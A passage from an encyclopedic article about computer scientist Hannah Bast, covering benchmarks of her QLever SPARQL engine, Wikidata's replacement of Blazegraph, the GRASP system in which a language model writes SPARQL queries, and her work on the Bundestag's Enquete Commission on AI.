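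The 2021 study compared QLever with Virtuoso, a database widely used in research, and Blazegraph, which ran Wikidata's official query service. All three ran on a PC with eight processor cores and 128 GB of memory. The graphs were Fbeasy (362 million facts), Freebase (1.9 billion) and Wikidata (6.9 billion). The researchers took example queries from Wikidata's service, simulated typing them from beginning to end, and asked for suggestions after zero, three and seven letters of each name. These are the results for Wikidata:

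| Engine | Within 0.2 s | Within 1 s | No answer after 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| QLever | 71% | 90% | 6% |
| Virtuoso | 35% | 53% | 24% |
| Blazegraph | 3% | 27% | 59% |

With QLever, a user would have to type an average of 2.9 letters before the right name appeared among the top seven suggestions. If the program ignored the rest of the query and ranked names only by general popularity, the user would have to type an average of 5.9 letters.

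Bast and colleagues made the comparison easier for the other two engines, such as by removing non-English text from those engines' copies of Wikidata and simplifying some queries. But they had extended QLever specifically for these suggestions, so the results do not show how it compares with the other engines on other tasks.

### Sparqloscope and outside tests

Bast, Kalmbach and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of tasks with Sparqloscope, a program that generates about 100 queries for any knowledge graph. Each query is designed to test one feature of SPARQL, so if an engine is slow on a query, the reason is fairly clear. The researchers compared six engines on two graphs. The smaller was the bibliography dblp, which Bast had helped its staff publish as a knowledge graph with a public SPARQL service, described in a joint 2024 paper. The larger was a subset of Wikidata with 7.9 billion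 facts, about 40% of the whole.

| Engine | dblp: median (s) | dblp: failed | Wikidata: median (s) | Wikidata: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QLever | 0.19 | 0% | 2.41 | 2.0% |
| Virtuoso | 0.55 | 4.9% | 15.84 | 14.7% |
| MillenniumDB | 2.54 | 0% | 69.97 | 30.4% |
| GraphDB | 11.52 | 0% | – | 61.8% |
| Blazegraph | 17.14 | 14.7% | – | 58.8% |
| Jena | 33.18 | 18.6% | – | 100% |

A dash means that more than half the queries failed, mostly because they exceeded the five-minute limit. MillenniumDB gave wrong results for almost all the numerical queries on Wikidata because its numbers overflowed.

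QLever was slower than Virtuoso at searching Wikidata for text anywhere inside a name. It took 190 seconds, compared with 83 for Virtuoso, because it compresses each name separately and has to decompress them all. But when the text had to be at the beginning of the name, QLever took 0.02 seconds and Virtuoso 85. QLever numbers the names in alphabetical order, so names with the same beginning have consecutive numbers, and it only has to find the first and last.

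QLever's developers chose these queries and naturally included features they had thought about and optimised. Bast and colleagues state that the benchmark hardly tests query planning and does not test updates. They present the comparison as a demonstration of Sparqloscope, not a complete evaluation.

Other developers have since used the same benchmark and reported better results for their own systems. Fluree, a company that sells a competing database, ran all 105 dblp queries on seven engines on one rented machine, and its own product came first on every overall measure. In *bikiDATA*, Posthumus, Hertling and colleagues (2026) compared QLever with their own Python library, which is based on the general-purpose database DuckDB. They report that their library was much faster when neither system had cached anything. But they used only queries that took longer than three seconds, and they translated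 them beforehand from SPARQL into SQL, DuckDB's language. Their test shows that QLever performs poorly on some queries, but not that it is slower overall.

The benchmarks agree better on Blazegraph. It was far behind QLever in both Freiburg studies, and Wikimedia's own engineers reached a similar view.

### Replacing Blazegraph at Wikidata

Wikidata has used Blazegraph for its public query service since 2015, but nobody has maintained the software since 2018, and it could not keep up as Wikidata grew. Wikimedia eventually split most scholarly articles off into a separate graph. In July 2025 Lydia Pintscher, who is responsible for Wikidata's product portfolio, told BigDATAwire (2025) that there was no final decision on a successor. Wikimedia had looked closely at QLever and MillenniumDB, among others, and required actively maintained open-source software. An update on Wikimedia Phabricator,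 the organisation's public task tracker, cites a benchmark from early 2025 that favoured QLever.

Wikimedia then planned a more demanding test. According to *Hypothesis WE2.5.1* on Wikimedia Phabricator, engineers would install QLever and Virtuoso in a Wikimedia data centre and replay real queries from the public service. This avoids the main weakness of Sparqloscope because the queries come from users rather than from a developer of one of the engines.

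On 20 January 2026 Wikimedia switched off the old Blazegraph service for the undivided graph, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. Scholia, a website that presents Wikidata's data on researchers and their publications, already had a second version that used QLever and the full graph. By May 2026 the Wikidata team had chosen QLever as its proposed replacement and asked the community for comments in *New Database Back End for WDQS*. The public service had not yet moved to QLever.

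Even without Wikidata's official service, QLever meets the group's own standard that software should work at full scale. Its largest public installation holds more than 160 billion facts from the protein database UniProt on an ordinary PC, according to the University of Freiburg. The chair also says that QLever is much faster than commercial software on far more expensive hardware, but its home page gives no measurements to support this.

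### GRASP: a language model that writes SPARQL

Autocompletion still requires the user to know some SPARQL. *GRASP* (Walter and Bast, 2025) lets people ask questions in ordinary language and uses a large language model to write the query. A model on its own usually produces grammatical SPARQL with made-up identifiers, because Wikidata has more than two billion distinct subjects, far too many to memorise.

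GRASP therefore gives the model a set of functions for exploring the graph. To find out who was governor of Ohio at the end of 2011, one of the paper's examples, the model can search for "governor of Ohio" and find the identifier Q17989863, then search for a predicate meaning "position held" and find P39. It can run a trial query, look at up to ten rows of the result and correct mistakes, for example if the query doesn't allow for a governor still in office, who has no end date. It then submits the final query. The model needs no extra training, and the instructions are the same for every graph. QLever runs the queries.

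Walter and Bast scored the answers by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both wrong and missing results. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GRASP scored 72.5 on QALD-10, a set of questions about Wikidata, compared with 71.0 for SPINACH, a similar system built only for Wikidata. On two other Wikidata tests, it led by about seven points. On the fourth, a set of harder requests from Wikidata users, GRASP scored 42.6 with an added feedback step. Walter and Bast count this as a record because SPINACH scored 39.2 when they re-marked its answers by their own method, although SPINACH's developers had reported 45.3.

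With the open model Qwen2.5 72B, the QALD-10 score rose from 43.8 without search functions to 61.7 with the standard set. One of the functions offered the same kind of context-sensitive search as QLever's autocompletion, but the model often had trouble using it properly, and simpler functions worked better overall.

GRASP scored poorly on two specialised graphs, with 17.3 on OpenStreetMap and 20.7 on UniProt, although each test had only 50 questions. On OpenStreetMap, the model found the right predicates in its searches but failed to use them. On all graphs, it sometimes made up predicates instead of searching for them, even after its queries had failed. On dblp, it could not work out how to find citations, which the graph links to papers only through a second kind of identifier. Walter and Bast note that experts find this hard too.

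These scores come from models of early 2025. In *Wikidata Search Traces*, Langlais (2026) tested newer models that explore Wikidata in a similar way and found that much of the remaining difficulty lies in how they handle the results they retrieve. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that runs on a single graphics processor, answered 60 of 100 questions correctly when large results went straight into its context window, and 74 when a program stored the results and the model looked only at the parts it needed.

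## The Bundestag commission and Bast's public account of AI

In 2018, Bast joined the Enquete Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The Bundestag had set it up that year to recommend how society could use the opportunities of AI and limit the risks, according to Wiley Industry News' *Computer scientist at the University of Kaiserslautern in the Enquete Commission* (2018). It had 38 members, half from the Bundestag and half outside experts, and first met on 27 September 2018.

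Another expert, the computational linguist Aljoscha Burchardt, described that meeting the next day in a panel discussion, printed in FIfF-Kommunikation's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019). Parliamentary television broadcast the meeting, where the 38 members did little more than introduce themselves. The politicians had backgrounds in fields including business, law and theology, and the experts ranged from engineers to people who worked on internet policy. Constanze Kurz, who chaired the discussion, pointed out that this commission advised only parliament. The government had its own advisers on AI, including a digital council and a data ethics commission.

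### Nomination by the Greens

The parties' parliamentary groups named the experts. The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), a membership list dated 12 June 2020, lists Bast under Alliance 90/The Greens. The Greens' other expert was Stefan Heumann. No announcement by the Greens explaining why they chose Bast has been found.

The nomination does not show that Bast belonged to the party or shared its views. Burchardt told the panel that the Free Democrats (FDP) had proposed him but that he belonged to no party and was there as a scientist. Kurz, who had sat on an earlier Enquete Commission, added that the experts are formally independent.

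When the University of Freiburg announced the appointment, Bast said she saw one of her tasks as providing "factual information" on what AI could do now and in the foreseeable future, what it could not do, and "what the risks really are". The word "really" suggests that she thought people were misjudging the risks, but she did not say whether they overestimated or underestimated them. Burchardt expected much the same of the commission as a whole. Its members would learn about the subject together, agree on what they were talking about, ease some fears, and identify both opportunities and uses to rule out.

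The members had not yet agreed on whether to meet in public. According to Burchardt, the Greens pressed for every meeting to be open. He often agreed with them, but not on this, because he thought politicians should be able to admit what they did not know and scientists should be able to speak without their employers watching.

### Deputy member of two project groups

The commission did much of its work in six project groups. Bast was a deputy member of the groups on health and mobility. Her expertise in route planning was more obviously relevant to the mobility group than to the health group.

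The word "deputy" says little about her standing. On the June 2020 list, each of the 19 experts has a place in two project groups, and whether it is a full or a deputy place depends entirely on who named the expert:

| Parliamentary group | Experts | Full places | Deputy places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) | 7 | 14 | 0 |
| Social Democrats (SPD) | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Alternative for Germany (AfD) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
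| Free Democrats (FDP) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| The Left | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Alliance 90/The Greens | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The Greens, the Left and the FDP each had one full place and one deputy place in every project group. The Greens and the Left always gave the full place to a member of parliament, while the FDP gave four of its six full places to experts. Katharina Zweig, a computer science professor who studies how automated decisions affect people, was a deputy for the Left in both of her groups.

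### The health group's recommendations

The health group, chaired by the Green member of parliament Anna Christmann, met from February to September 2019. The Bundestag's published summary of the group's preliminary results, dated 18 December 2019, lists Bast as a deputy expert member. The summary gives the majority's position, and members who disagreed could add their dissent only in the final report. Because the summary does not name who proposed or wrote any of the recommendations, none of them can be taken as Bast's own view.

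The group began with existing and possible uses of AI. Image recognition can help to find cancer early, and speech analysis may pick up signs of Alzheimer's disease that people miss. Some hospitals already had software in intensive care that monitored blood values for early signs of sepsis. The group also discussed software that tries to predict illness before symptoms appear. Its developers need data from healthy people for comparison, and the group asked whether collecting so much medical data was desirable at all.

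The group thought hospitals first needed better computer systems. It cited an estimate by Germany's university hospitals that each was underinvesting in IT by 5 to 10 million euros a year, and wanted the federal and state governments to close this gap together. It also asked the federal government to produce a strategy for AI in health care within a year, with concrete steps and funding for the following five years. It called for training in AI across the health professions.

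The most detailed proposal concerned patient data. Patients would choose which data to release for research, and could limit or withdraw their consent. Local trust centres would anonymise the data or replace the names with codes. A national register, or a network of registers, would store this data and give researchers access to it. The system would require hospitals to record data in compatible formats, and the federal and state governments to harmonise their data protection rules.

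The summary does not specify how patients could withdraw data after anonymisation. A trust centre that has replaced a name with a code can still find that person's records, but if it has removed every link to the person, nobody can tell which records to delete.

TMF, a German organisation for medical research networks, welcomed the preliminary results (TMF, 2019). It called for prompt talks on a uniform nationwide data protection practice and wanted public investment in health IT to depend on whether researchers could also use the new systems.

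Authorities test a medical product in one particular version before approving it, but a system that keeps learning may behave differently later. The group therefore asked the government to push for European approval rules that would allow such systems to develop further. It suggested that health insurers might pay for new products during a trial phase. For liability, it recommended clear certification standards and asked the government to consider compulsory insurance for manufacturers.

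The group did not want AI to replace nursing staff, and it wanted decisions about which tasks machines take over to be based on quality of care rather than pressure to cut costs. It also wanted patients to be able to refuse the use of AI, but only if this did not cause disproportionate extra costs for the health system or put other patients at a disadvantage. If an AI diagnosis became much cheaper than a doctor's, insurers could use this condition to argue that refusing it cost too much.

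### The mobility group's recommendations

Daniela Kluckert of the FDP chaired the mobility group, which met from October 2019 to July 2020. The commission released a short version of its results on 25 September 2020, according to *Arbeit mit KI und trotz KI* (2020), a press release by the SPD parliamentary group. The Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Mobilität“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020) again gives the majority position and names Bast as a deputy expert.

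The part closest to her research is about journeys that combine several means of transport, such as a shared car, a train and a bus. The group considered free access to data and standardised data exchange central to improving these journeys. A route-planning program cannot suggest a bus if the operator does not share its timetable. It also has to match stops that operators name differently, as Bast's 2020 classifier does.

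The group also worried that a few platforms could gain a monopoly over bookings and travel data. It suggested European rules of conduct, along with competition law that guarantees a fair exchange of data. Bast had inside knowledge of one large platform, since Google Maps had adopted transfer patterns.

For rural areas, the group wanted to promote car sharing, shared rides and self-driving public transport. It suggested tax incentives for people who share their private cars, and wanted successful local transport pilots to become regular services. An additional service can shorten Bast's 15-hour wait for the bus to the next village, which a better algorithm cannot do.

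The group wanted the government and parliament to require Deutsche Bahn, the national railway company, to introduce existing AI methods as quickly as possible and to set milestones for future ones. It urged them to use the German state's influence as the company's main shareholder. For aviation, the group called for a unified European airspace, without which many of the efficiency gains from AI would be impossible. It found that AI in shipping was still at an early stage and recommended more research on supply chains.

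The group also wanted faster mobile networks, more test sites and clearer laws. It advised legislators to check which liability rules already applied to self-driving vehicles before writing new ones. To avoid slowing development, it likewise recommended that certifiers, who formally check that a system meets a standard, start with the standards for systems without AI and add new ones if necessary.

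That advice fits poorly with the group's call for a research programme on how to verify AI systems, a field it considered still almost untouched. If so, a certificate under the older standards might reveal little about how a learning system would behave in unfamiliar situations. The health group had put more emphasis on adapting approval procedures to learning systems from the beginning. Bast belonged to both groups, but their summaries do not show which approach she preferred.

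The COVID-19 pandemic began while the mobility group was working. Its members warned that some of the forecasts they had used, especially for aviation and the car industry, no longer held. They stood by their recommendations but thought later studies might change the order of priority.

The commission presented its work at a public event on 28 September 2020. The Bundestag's programme, *Mit Künstlicher Intelligenz jetzt Zukunft gemeinsam gestalten!* (2020), lists nine of the 19 experts as speakers in three panels. Wolfgang Ecker, Sami Haddadin and Andrea Martin were on the health and mobility panel, and Christmann gave the Greens' closing statement. The programme does not list Bast as a speaker.

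### The final report

The commission presented its final report of about 800 pages on 28 October 2020, after two years in which its members had debated and "sometimes also argued", according to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020). Schröder and Röspel (2020), two members of the commission who compiled excerpts for trade unionists, count 71 dissenting opinions in the report and six replies to them, as well as 94 meetings of the full commission and its project groups. The report has a general part, on subjects such as data, law and ethics, and one part from each project group.

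The commission's recommendations do not take effect by themselves. In a parliamentary question of 26 March 2020, published by the Bundestag (2020), the Greens said they wanted the government to act on them before the report was finished. They argued that an Enquete Commission has an effect only if the government examines its recommendations and carries them out promptly where possible. This argument also appears in the Bundesregierung's reply, *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*. Christmann was the first of the members who put the question.

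The general part of the report first defines AI broadly, as intelligent systems that people design to solve complex problems by collecting and analysing data. A route planner could fit this definition. But the commission then focused on learning systems, which use data to work out how to perform a task, and from then on used "AI system" to mean only these.

Most of the work Bast is known for is not AI under the narrower definition, although her group's classifier for station names and the language model in GRASP are. She therefore joined the commission as a computer scientist with a wide knowledge of algorithms, not as a specialist in the kind of AI it mainly studied.

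This outside view could still be useful. Burchardt said at the 2018 panel that machine learning was solving the easiest problems. He hoped that German researchers would develop methods that needed less data, were easier to understand and made more use of existing knowledge. Knowledge graphs, which Bast had worked on for years, store such knowledge explicitly, though Burchardt did not mention her work.

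In the excerpts that Schröder and Röspel selected, the commission also states that no AI system came anywhere near human abilities. It adds that researchers disagreed about how close AI could ever come, and that AI was very unlikely to come close in the short or medium term. The commission therefore focused on weak AI, meaning systems that perform particular tasks without general human abilities.

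The statement about existing systems was reasonable in 2020, but the forecast now looks wrong. By late 2026, a single general-purpose model could do many kinds of intellectual work at the level of human experts. The forecast is part of the commission's collective text, so it should not count as a wrong prediction by Bast.

### Explaining chatbots on television

In 2023 Bast discussed the new chatbots with the physicist and presenter Harald Lesch and the science editor Marco Smolla on *Terra X Lesch & Co*, a German public television format that is also on YouTube. Schenk, who recommended the programme on a website run by the insurer Ergo, wrote that Bast used vivid examples and tried out AI live.

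They discussed whether programs such as ChatGPT, Bard and the image generator Dall-E are really intelligent, how language models work, and how these differ from search engines and from programs that people write themselves. They also discussed why the breakthrough, if it was one, had come just then, how quickly the technology would develop, and what it would mean for jobs, the economy and society. Schenk's article lists these questions but not Bast's answers.

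The comparison with search engines was close to her own work. A search engine such as CompleteSearch draws on existing documents, while a language model composes a new answer using patterns learned from its training text, so the answer can be fluent but wrong. A programmer can trace why a program that people wrote step by step, such as a route planner, suggested a particular journey. Nobody can trace a large language model's answer in the same way, because the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers learned in training.

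Bast's most specific published statements about what language models can do are in her 2025 paper with Walter on GRASP. They found that models can answer many questions about Wikidata if they can search it. That finding held up in Langlais's 2026 tests of newer models, but the paper's scores are out of date.

In her 2018 statement, Bast set out what she wanted to explain to parliament but took no position on how dangerous AI is or which laws it needs. The project groups collectively made many proposals on risks and regulation, including data protection, liability and certification.
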